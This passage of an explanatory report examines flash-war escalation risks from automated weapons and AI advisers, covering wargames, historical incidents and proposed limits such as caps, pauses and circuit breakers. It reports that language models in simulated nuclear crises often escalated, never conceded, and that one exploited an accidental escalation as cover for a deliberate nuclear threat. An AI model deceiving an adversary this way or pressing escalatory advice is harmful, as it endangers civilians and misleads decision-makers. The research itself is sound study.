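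| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's typical highest action | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | Between threatening cities and a final nuclear warning |
| Times a side reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline, even while losing, and its opponents learned that they could press it safely. But it crossed Payne's tactical nuclear threshold in every game that had a deadline. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. A government that judged such a system by its behaviour in a slow crisis could also misjudge how it would act under a deadline.

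### What the deadlines measured

The deadlines were set in turns rather than seconds, so a model had at least as much time to think about its last turn as about its first. The experiment therefore tested how a player behaves when it is running out of chances to act, which is closer to the pressure to strike before it is too late than to a shortage of decision time. A machine-speed exchange could combine the two, but Payne's results provide little evidence about hurried judgement.

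The deadline games also used different stories, as Payne acknowledges. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, they were told that losing would mean the end of their government. A model might have escalated in these scenarios even without a deadline. A better test would run the same story with and without a deadline, many times for each pair of models.

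### Accidents that only escalated

Payne added accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised acts and technical failures. They could occur whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The game then had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of replacing that action with one that was one to three steps higher, and the chance was greater if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. The game disclosed the accident only to the side that had it.

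If each nuclear-level action has a 10 percent chance of an accident, a model that takes ten such actions has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a blog post, reports 46 accidents in the 21 games. It objects that all of them made the action more severe, whereas real orders can also fail to arrive and real weapons can fail to fire.

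The rule produced two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, but the game turned both into attacks on the enemy's population. Only Gemini, in the third case, chose all-out war. Payne explains this, but elsewhere cites GPT-5.2's two cases as evidence that it was willing to wage all-out nuclear war.

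The accidents are still useful for studying how models deal with an act nobody ordered. Some models exploited them. One reasoned that an accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because its opponent did not know the escalation was an accident. This is the opposite of Morgan's advice to tell an adversary promptly when an act was unauthorised.

### Why no model gave way

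Eight of the 30 options were concessions or withdrawals, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The models de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices.

Payne suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game gave a player trying to win little reason to concede. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. No game could end in a negotiated settlement. In several scenarios, the instructions also warned that a country that backed down would lose its allies or its standing.

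The rules cannot fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. The tournament had no human players, who would have been a useful comparison. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings and that newer models would soon replace those tested, as they now have.

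The models were not controlling weapons either. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody was giving "a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already used such systems for advice.

### Later tests

League and Dawson soon got different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

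The change suggests that a model's instructions may matter more than any general tendency to escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead attribute escalation to training texts that contain far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right. Both could be true, since an order to win may lead a model to draw on the strategies that are most common in its training texts.

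The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) of CSIS and the technology company Scale AI. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend actions in 151 invented situations, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but the models recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

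These figures are less inconsistent with Payne's 95 percent than they look. Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47.$$

The difference in counting methods therefore explains part of the gap. The rest may come from Payne's rules and scenarios, or from losing to an opponent turn after turn, which a single question cannot reproduce.

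Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were often inconsistent. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. The models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, although some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent model is not necessarily cautious.

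The multiple-choice format left out some of the most useful advice in an uncertain crisis, such as asking for more information or sending a private message. This test also had no human answers for comparison. Still, the results weaken the claim that current models generally turn quickly to nuclear weapons, and they give a more ordinary reason to distrust the models' advice.

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. Matlin thinks such games are useful for finding faults in AI advisers before anyone relies on them. Doing so would also require human players, because these experiments tested what models recommend or choose, while the danger that Price and colleagues describe also depends on whether leaders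 follow the advice.

If staff ask a model for advice only once, it may recommend a nuclear threat that it would not recommend if asked again a moment later. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement with little extra effort, as long as someone has time to read all the answers.

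## How often a local clash becomes a wider war

A fast exchange of fire, or bad advice from software, leads to a wider war only if political leaders order further attacks or the first exchange sets off other automatic systems. Nobody has seen the second happen between armed forces, but the long record of how leaders respond to incidents is fairly reassuring.

### Why many incidents end without war

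*Wars Are Not Accidents*, a 2024 essay by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, takes the sceptical view that few wars start without leaders' authorisation and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. The United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down its U-2 over Cuba in 1962. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers with a drone, and that April Iran attacked Israel with a large salvo of drones and missiles. Neither attack started a full-scale war. Lin-Greenberg thinks that avoiding war in such cases requires leaders to keep in contact, directly or through others, and to find an ending that both sides can call a success.

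War is ruinous, so even governments already fighting usually want to contain it, as Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* argues. Analysts who look only at the disputes that led to war will miss this restraint. The danger of inadvertent escalation can also deter war between states that could destroy each other, according to *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear competition. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) go further and argue that a military mishap may give a government a pretext for war but does not cause one.

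A rivalry can continue after a state absorbs an attack. Israel and Iran fought a war in June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Governments started both wars deliberately, which is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's argument about accidents.

A bigger problem is that a count of unauthorised wars leaves out wars that leaders authorised but the other side never meant to provoke, such as China's intervention in Korea in 1950. The rarity of unauthorised wars is therefore good evidence that machines or junior officers seldom start wars by themselves, but much weaker evidence that leaders seldom misread each other.

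### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested whether having people on board makes this much difference.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. In the scenario, an invented country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12, lost with the four people on board.

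None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

Seven games is a very small sample, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. If three of the teams had been inclined to strike regardless of which aircraft they lost, the chance that exactly those three would lose the crewed aircraft was 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

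The results support the idea that unmanned weapons give leaders more room to hold back. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's later remark that drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder". But the players all acted for the United States, with no opposing team, and in a real crisis civilians would make the final decision. The players also had half an hour to discuss a single loss. An automated exchange might destroy 50 drones in that time, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones to spare. In another of his games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone, which fits Leys's expectation of more frequent but milder crises.

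### A collision near Hainan, 2001

An American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided at 9:07 a.m. on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3, with 24 people on board, landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 26 minutes later.

The most dangerous decision, whether to shoot down the EP-3, may have come during those 26 minutes. Taipei Times (2001) relayed a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the pilot of a second Chinese fighter asked for permission to fire and ground control refused. A source told the newspaper that shooting would have been an act of war, whereas the collision was an accident. The account comes from unnamed sources and flatters the Chinese officers, so it may not be accurate.

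The two governments moved much more slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), China made its first public statement after about 13 hours, and the American commander in the Pacific spoke after about 18. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an American diplomat recalls that officials did not initially know the crew's condition. They spent the following days getting access to the crew and exchanging drafts of a letter. China wanted a formal apology. The final letter, dated 11 April, said the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and "very sorry" that the aircraft had entered Chinese airspace without verbal clearance, but accepted no blame for the collision. The crew flew home the next day.

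If a Chinese air-defence system had been set to fire on any aircraft that brought down a Chinese fighter, ground control would have had no chance to refuse permission. Diplomats would still have had 11 days to negotiate, but they would have been negotiating over the deaths of 24 Americans. A letter saying sorry twice seems unlikely to have settled that dispute.

### An American drone near Iran, 2019

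On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a drone worth about $130 million. The two countries disagreed about whether it had been in Iranian airspace. Relations were already bad because President Trump had withdrawn from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The World's *Ladder theory Part I* (2022) describes the shootdown as having many of the conditions for a broader war.

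American leaders had about a day before their planned response. Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites, then cancelled them. He said he cancelled them ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him the strikes would kill about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

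An Iranian commander said his forces had decided not to shoot at an American P-8 aircraft flying nearby with 35 people on board. If that is true, a battery programmed to fire at every intruder might have turned the loss of a drone into the largest loss of American military lives in years.

An automatic American reply would have removed the day of deliberation. The reply might not have been worse than the strikes Trump first approved, because a missile aimed only at the Iranian launcher would probably have killed far fewer than 150 people. But it would have killed somebody in a dispute in which only a drone had been lost so far, and Iranian leaders would then have had to decide how to respond to a death, as Lin-Greenberg's crewed-aircraft teams did.

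### An Indian missile fired by mistake, 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a missile, almost certainly a supersonic BrahMos, into Pakistan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43:43, three minutes before it crossed the border. It crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody.

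When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, Pakistan had 6 minutes and 46 seconds from detection to impact. India could not destroy the missile in flight, and it did not use the military hotline to warn Pakistan. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reports that Indian air force officials were shutting down their missile systems to prevent more launches. India publicly admitted the accident only after two days. It first blamed a technical malfunction and later human error. The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* cites an Indian air force inquiry that found a crew had left the missile's combat connectors plugged in.

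According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Pakistan's military said publicly it had not tried to shoot the missile down because its peacetime procedures differ from its wartime ones. It grounded aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly kept frontline bases on alert until 14 March.

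Automation would have done the most harm in this case. A system that returned fire when a missile crossed the border would have launched before the Indian missile landed, and about two days before India explained what had happened. It might also have hit the wrong place. Pakistani officials said they first detected the missile near Sirsa, but Indian officials said it came from near Ambala, about 175 km away. Somebody in Pakistan had to recognize that a single missile with no obvious target was an unlikely way to start a war, much as Petrov did when his warning system reported five.

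### Whether past restraint applies to faster fighting

In each of these cases, leaders were responding to a single event that had done little damage by the time they heard of it, so they could overlook it or accept an awkward explanation. Fast weapons don't necessarily reduce the time leaders have to decide what to do after an exchange of fire, but they can increase the damage leaders would have to overlook.

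Even a long record of restraint leaves room for a substantial risk. Suppose that leaders had absorbed 100 comparable incidents without a war. The true risk could still be about 3 percent per incident, since

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05,$$

which means that a risk of that size would produce 100 peaceful outcomes about one time in 20. If cheap drones then led to 50 incidents a year, a 3 percent risk would make the chance of at least one war in a year about 78 percent. The true risk could equally be close to zero. These figures also assume that the next incident resembles the earlier ones, and a machine-speed exchange would not.

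The fighting between India and Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025 is a harder test because it was much larger. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes India's use of cruise missiles, Pakistan's use of ballistic missiles and the first drone warfare between the two countries. Both governments tried to limit the escalation, though each was sometimes surprised by the other's choices. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, and American diplomacy helped end the fighting. This is good evidence that nuclear states can stop after several days of missile attacks, but both governments had hours to take stock, and the United States had time to call them both.

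Restraint may also encourage the next attack. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability Under Pressure*, thinks India was testing the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, assuming Pakistan would absorb punishment rather than escalate. Stimson expects crises between the two countries to become more severe. If so, the record that sceptics cite partly reflects governments learning how much force they can use without starting a wider war.

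According to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that during that conflict the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos fired at Nur Khan airbase was nuclear. The essay *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* uses his figure to argue that fast missiles leave too little time for deliberation, but acknowledges that the figure is unverified. It is plausible if Pakistan detected the missile late, because a BrahMos covers roughly 30 to 40 km in that time.

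Although the missile was 30 seconds from impact, Pakistan could wait to see what it did before deciding whether to retaliate, and Pakistan did wait. Waiting is safe only for a government that expects to be able to retaliate afterwards. Nur Khan is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, so Pakistani leaders had some reason to wonder whether the attack was meant to take that ability away.

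### When conventional attacks threaten nuclear forces

Barry Posen, whose fears about Soviet radars and submarines are part of this problem, has written about it most fully. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a large conventional war could push leaders into decisions they neither intended nor wanted, unless they recognised the pressures beforehand. He developed the argument in *Inadvertent Escalation* (2014), first published in 1991.

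His argument has three parts. The first is the security dilemma, in which measures that make one state safer leave another less safe. A navy that hunts submarines to protect its own supply ships may also sink those carrying the enemy's nuclear missiles. The second is the fog of war, which keeps the enemy from knowing what it has lost and whether the attacker meant to destroy it. The third is offensive military doctrine. Officers prefer to strike early and deep in enemy territory, and the radars, airfields and command posts they attack may also serve nuclear forces.

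Instead of firing nuclear weapons at once, leaders under such an attack may disperse their missiles, raise the alert or give commanders advance authority to launch. The attacker may mistake these precautions for preparations to strike. Atlantic Council (2021) distinguishes a second danger, in which a state uses a weapon that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and its opponent fears the warhead is nuclear. The attack on Nur Khan raised both dangers, although BrahMos probably carries only conventional warheads.

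A simple example shows why speed matters. Suppose that country B has 20 air-defence radars, and that five of them also watch for nuclear missiles. B's leaders would see the loss of any three of those five as a possible prelude to a nuclear strike. Country A does not know which radars have the second role, so it destroys all of them in no particular order. On average, it will destroy the third of the shared radars with attack number

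$$\frac{3 \times (20+1)}{5+1} = 10.5.$$

If A destroys two radars a day, this takes just over five days. After the first shared radar goes silent, B can privately tell A what it was for, and A can take the other shared radars off its target list. If A's drones destroy one radar every two minutes, it takes 21 minutes. By then A's commanders may know only that the attack is going well, and B's only that several screens have gone blank. Leaders on both sides may still not know that the attacks have reached B's nuclear warning system, which nobody in A decided to target.

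A border clash could not do this unless A's leaders authorised a broad campaign or linked weapons started one. The danger is therefore greatest once a war between nuclear states is under way, and smaller if B has missile submarines that are safe from attack.

The war in Ukraine is some evidence that Posen's mechanism does not lead quickly to nuclear use. Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023) warned that Russia could face use-or-lose choices as it used up missiles that can carry nuclear warheads and as sanctions and attacks weakened its command systems. Ukraine has since struck Russian early-warning radars and, in June 2025, bomber bases, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to see those strikes as the start of a nuclear attack. The same strikes by the United States would alarm them much more.

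### Johnson's extension to AI

In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) applies Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation to AI. Software that finds submarines and mobile launchers would worsen the security dilemma, even if its owner wanted it only for conventional war. Too much information, some of it false, would add to the fog of war. AI would also make conventional missiles and drones better at the deep attacks that offensive doctrines favour. Johnson adds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, which may increase Beijing's fears.

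The strongest part of his argument is that exaggerated fears matter too, but this also makes the argument hard to test. Almost any new weapon could frighten somebody, and several he lists, such as hypersonic missiles, would be alarming even without AI.

Johnson's evidence on disinformation is weaker, and he acknowledges that its effect in a nuclear crisis is "empirically untested". His main example is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, he writes that false stories on social media inflamed Indian politics and led to military retaliation. But a suicide bomber had just killed 40 Indian paramilitary police. India had ordered raids after an attack in 2016, so it might well have ordered airstrikes in 2019 without any false stories. The airstrikes were also deliberate, which makes them a poor example of inadvertent escalation.

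Johnson, like Payne, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* that uncertainty about an opponent's AI could encourage caution. He doubts that better intelligence would calm a crisis, because both sides would need equal access to it, confidence in its accuracy, and benign intentions. These conditions seem too demanding. If B's software could quickly and reliably confirm that B's missiles were intact after the radars went silent, B's leaders would have less reason to hurry, whatever A knew or intended.

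## Limits that must be set before the fighting starts

Better information helps leaders only while they can still act on it. If an exchange of fire ends before anyone can intervene, people control it only through what they did beforehand. Engineers decide what a weapon can do, commanders decide where and when to switch it on, and governments may agree on limits with their rivals.

According to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when or where. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed restricting the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack. It mainly wants to protect civilians, but the same restrictions can limit escalation because they rule out some outcomes without anyone having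 to predict them.

### Bounds on area, time and targets

A bounded weapon attacks only certain kinds of target, within a marked area and until a set time. It can follow these rules without a radio link, which is useful when an enemy is jamming. Bounds can also keep a weapon from crossing an escalation threshold, for instance by making it turn back at a border.

Moving targets are a problem for this approach. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches drones at a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, the Pentagon's rules leave it unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 40 km/h, a tank could be 13 km away in any direction. The drones might have to search about 560 square kilometres, where they could find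 vehicles the commander had not meant to target. A smaller search area would let the tanks escape.

Enemies can also get around some of these limits. False satellite-navigation signals can make a drone misjudge which side of a border it is on, and decoys can trick it into attacking the wrong target. A time limit is harder to defeat because the drone can carry its own clock. But none of these limits slows the fighting. At one exchange a second, a weapon allowed to fight for only ten minutes has time for 600 exchanges.

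Some limits exist only in orders. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can apparently find, track and attack targets by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision. A commander who is losing can change an order requiring that in minutes. A limit built into the hardware would prevent this, but nobody could lift it for a good reason either.

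### Caps and forced pauses

A cap limits how much force a system may use, or how many times it may reply, before a person renews its authority. If each exchange carries a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, as in the earlier illustration, a government willing to accept a total risk of 10 percent could set the cap at about 100 replies. Without a cap, the total risk depends on how fast the enemy fires.

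The cap on replies has to apply to the whole force. If 20 batteries may each reply ten times, each battery adds only about 1 percent to the risk, but together they can make 200 replies, with a total risk of 18 percent. To share a single cap of 100 replies, the batteries need a network that keeps count, and an enemy can jam it. Dividing the cap beforehand avoids this problem but gives each battery only five replies, so the one under attack may run out before the others have fired.

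A cap on size also needs a sensible unit. If the cap counts missiles, one fired at a border post counts the same as one fired at a capital, so the cap works best with a list of permitted targets.

A forced pause stops a system after a set number of shots or seconds. The pause has to last long enough for somebody to learn what happened, which might take ten minutes, although a five-second pause was enough for a stock exchange. Designers must also decide what the system does if no order comes. If it holds its fire, the enemy can disable it by jamming the link. If it resumes by itself, the pause only delays the fighting. Even with a working link, an operator who has let the system continue 50 times in a row may do so again without thinking.

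### Keeping nuclear command separate

Separating conventional weapons from nuclear command makes it harder for a fast fight to spread to nuclear forces. An alarm in an air-defence network should not be able to raise the nuclear alert or activate pre-delegated launch authority unless a person decides to allow it. A government can also keep the other side's nuclear radars and command posts off its target lists. This would reduce the danger Posen described, but only if the government knows which radars and command posts serve nuclear forces.

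Under a 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. The lists cover sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not warning radars. Adding radars would help an attacker who wanted to blind the other side. A government could also protect ordinary air defences by claiming that they had a nuclear role. Completely separating nuclear and conventional systems is expensive, because the same satellites and radars often serve both forces.

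### A patrol that may only defend itself

Suppose country A sends a destroyer to patrol a strait 40 km from country B's coast. The ship's system is allowed to automatically intercept anything within 25 km that flies like an anti-ship missile, but it is not allowed to fire at the launcher. To attack the launcher, the captain needs approval from a headquarters ashore, which takes at least ten minutes.

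The ship carries 24 interceptors. It fires two at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of a hit, so a missile has a 4 percent chance of getting past both. B has a coastal battery that can fire four missiles every two minutes. If it fires three salvos, the chance that at least one of the 12 missiles gets through is

$$1 - 0.96^{12} \approx 0.39.$$

The third salvo uses up the last interceptors about five minutes after the attack began, and headquarters has not yet answered.

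Now suppose the ship may fire back automatically and has a 70 percent chance of destroying the battery after each salvo. The chance that a missile gets through in three salvos falls to about 20 percent. The defensive rule therefore nearly doubles the danger to the crew in a real attack.

False alarms are the main reason to accept this disadvantage. If the radar mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, the defensive system wastes two interceptors and B loses nothing. The other system might also fire at a battery that had done nothing and kill its crew, which would give B a real attack to respond to.

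Which rule is better depends on how likely a real attack and a false alarm are. Suppose that on a tense day the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 100. The defensive rule then adds only about one in 5,000 to the daily chance of a missile getting through, while automatic return fire creates a one in 100 chance of attacking B by mistake. In an open war, where B attacks every day, the defensive rule would add 19 percentage points to the daily chance of a missile getting through. Judging by these invented numbers, A should use the rule for a patrol in a crisis and might sensibly drop it once a war is under way.

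If B knows about the rule, it can exploit it. B can leave its launchers in the open because they are safe from an immediate reply. It can send 12 cheap drones that fly like missiles, wait for the destroyer to fire all 24 interceptors at them, and then launch the real missiles. Or it can attack with something the rule doesn't cover, such as a boat full of explosives. A can reduce these risks with cheaper interceptors, a second ship, or another preset rule that makes the destroyer withdraw once half its interceptors are gone. A can also warn B that headquarters may order an attack on the launchers later, so they are safe only for a few minutes.

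Suppose B's ships follow the same rule. If a false alarm led one of A's ships to launch interceptors, a nearby B ship might still mistake them for incoming missiles and fire its own. The two ships could empty their magazines at each other's interceptors. That would be expensive and leave both almost defenceless, but neither system would have targeted a ship or the shore.

### What American policy requires

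The Pentagon also treats defensive weapons differently. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The destroyer's defensive system would not need this approval because the directive exempts supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. A system that could also fire at the coastal battery would probably fall outside the exemption.

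All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security explains that this does not require constant human control. American officials have deliberately left the phrase flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Developers must test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts, and analyse any unexpected behaviour. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

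These rules help with escalation only indirectly, because the directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", attacks on things the commander did not mean to attack. In a flash war, only the first shot has to be unintended, and each commander may have intended the later ones. The directive does not require a cap on replies or a forced pause. It also exempts from senior review weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. That could include jamming, which began the exchange across the river.

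Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews more transparent.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the directive to be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision schedule. No new text appears to have been made public by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control. It defines control as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, but does not require the correction to come in time.

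In a June letter about the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents in hastily fielded systems. One such incident could lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more of these rules into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's June draft of the 2027 defence bill. The draft would require a way to intervene in or end an engagement, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how each system selected its targets. It would also set up a collection of data on failures and near misses. Leaders could use these records to find out after a clash whether their own software had malfunctioned, which neither government could do in Leys's most pessimistic scenario. The draft would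 bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. It would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### Why both sides have to stop

A circuit breaker is a rule or device that halts automated activity at a preset limit. An army can install one only in its own weapons. Suppose army A's system pauses for five minutes after ten exchanges, while army B's keeps firing a missile every ten seconds, so B fires 30 missiles without a reply. If B knows the rule, it can trigger the pause with a few cheap drones and then attack.

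How sure must A be that B will stop too? Suppose that neither side wants a wider war. If both stop, A loses nothing more, and if both fight on, it loses 10. If A fights on while B stops, it wins the skirmish but makes a wider war more likely, which counts as a loss of 2. If A stops alone, it loses 40. Stopping is better for A if the probability *q* that B will stop satisfies

$$40(1-q) < 10(1-q) + 2q, \quad \text{which means} \quad q > \frac{30}{32} \approx 0.94.$$

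If A's interceptors keep working during the pause, A might lose only 15 by stopping alone. It would then need to be only about 71 percent sure that the other side will stop too. A breaker that stops attacks but leaves defences running therefore requires much less trust.

In *Preventing a flash war*, a paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, an American army officer, and two colleagues argue that human oversight may only delay escalation unless there is a way to stop it on every side. They want arms treaties to require mutual breakers in all military AI systems. When fighting grew too quickly, the breakers would pause or scale back attacks but leave reconnaissance running so that commanders could see what was happening. Brown and his colleagues concede that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the trigger, and that defenders might lose some battles,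 but they think this is worth accepting to keep a skirmish from becoming a war.

The proposed trigger is an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. This might work for a campaign that grows over several days, but it would be of little use in the first minute of a border clash. The two sides would also disagree about the numbers. A simple event that both can observe, such as a missile crossing the border, would be a better trigger, though their counts may still differ. If sides A and B agree to stop after ten shots, but A's sensors have counted ten and B's only seven, B will fire again after A has stopped. A's leaders may then think that B has broken the agreement.

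Verification would be harder still, because a government can replace a weapon's software after inspectors have gone home. Showing inspectors the code might also reveal how to defeat the weapon. Brown and colleagues cite the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but its inspectors deal with shells, which they can count and watch being destroyed.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Each side would keep sealed records of its engagements and use a cryptographic code to prove later that it had not altered them. These records could help settle a dispute, but they could not prove in advance that a breaker would work, and the sensors might have recorded something false.

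Each side's breaker can trip without any contact between the two sides, but they need contact to restart safely. If both systems resume automatically after five minutes, each side has a reason to fire just before the other's system comes back on. It would be safer to keep attacks off until a person on each side orders a restart, ideally after the two governments have talked. The channel they use must work despite jamming, and its messages must be hard to forge, because a fake order to stop would be a very effective way to halt an opponent's attacks.

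Brown and colleagues are right that a one-sided pause is dangerous, but other one-sided limits are more useful. In the earlier model of growing replies, one side could stop the growth alone by replying with sufficiently less force than it received. The destroyer's rule also works without B's cooperation, because it prevents a false alarm on board from launching a missile at B's coast.

### Hotlines are too slow for the exchange itself

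Agreements between governments mostly work before or after a fast exchange. During one, an agreement has an effect only if it has already changed how the weapons behave or how close together they are.

Hotlines grew out of the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A direct teleprinter link opened in August 1963. President Johnson used it in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS *Liberty*. He told Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. The message went out about three hours after the attack began, soon enough to explain the aircraft. In three hours, automated weapons exchanging fire once a second could complete more than 10,000 exchanges.

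A modern call might connect two officers in five minutes, but 300 exchanges could take place in that time. If each carries a 0.1 percent risk, the total risk is 26 percent. The officers could still use the call to prevent a second round of exchanges, or to warn the other side about a malfunction before it sees the effects.

A hotline also needs somebody willing to use it. India did not use its military hotline when it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Relations later improved somewhat, and in November 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he and the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels for defusing problems. Their navies also met in Hawaii that month for talks on maritime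 safety.

### Rules for close encounters

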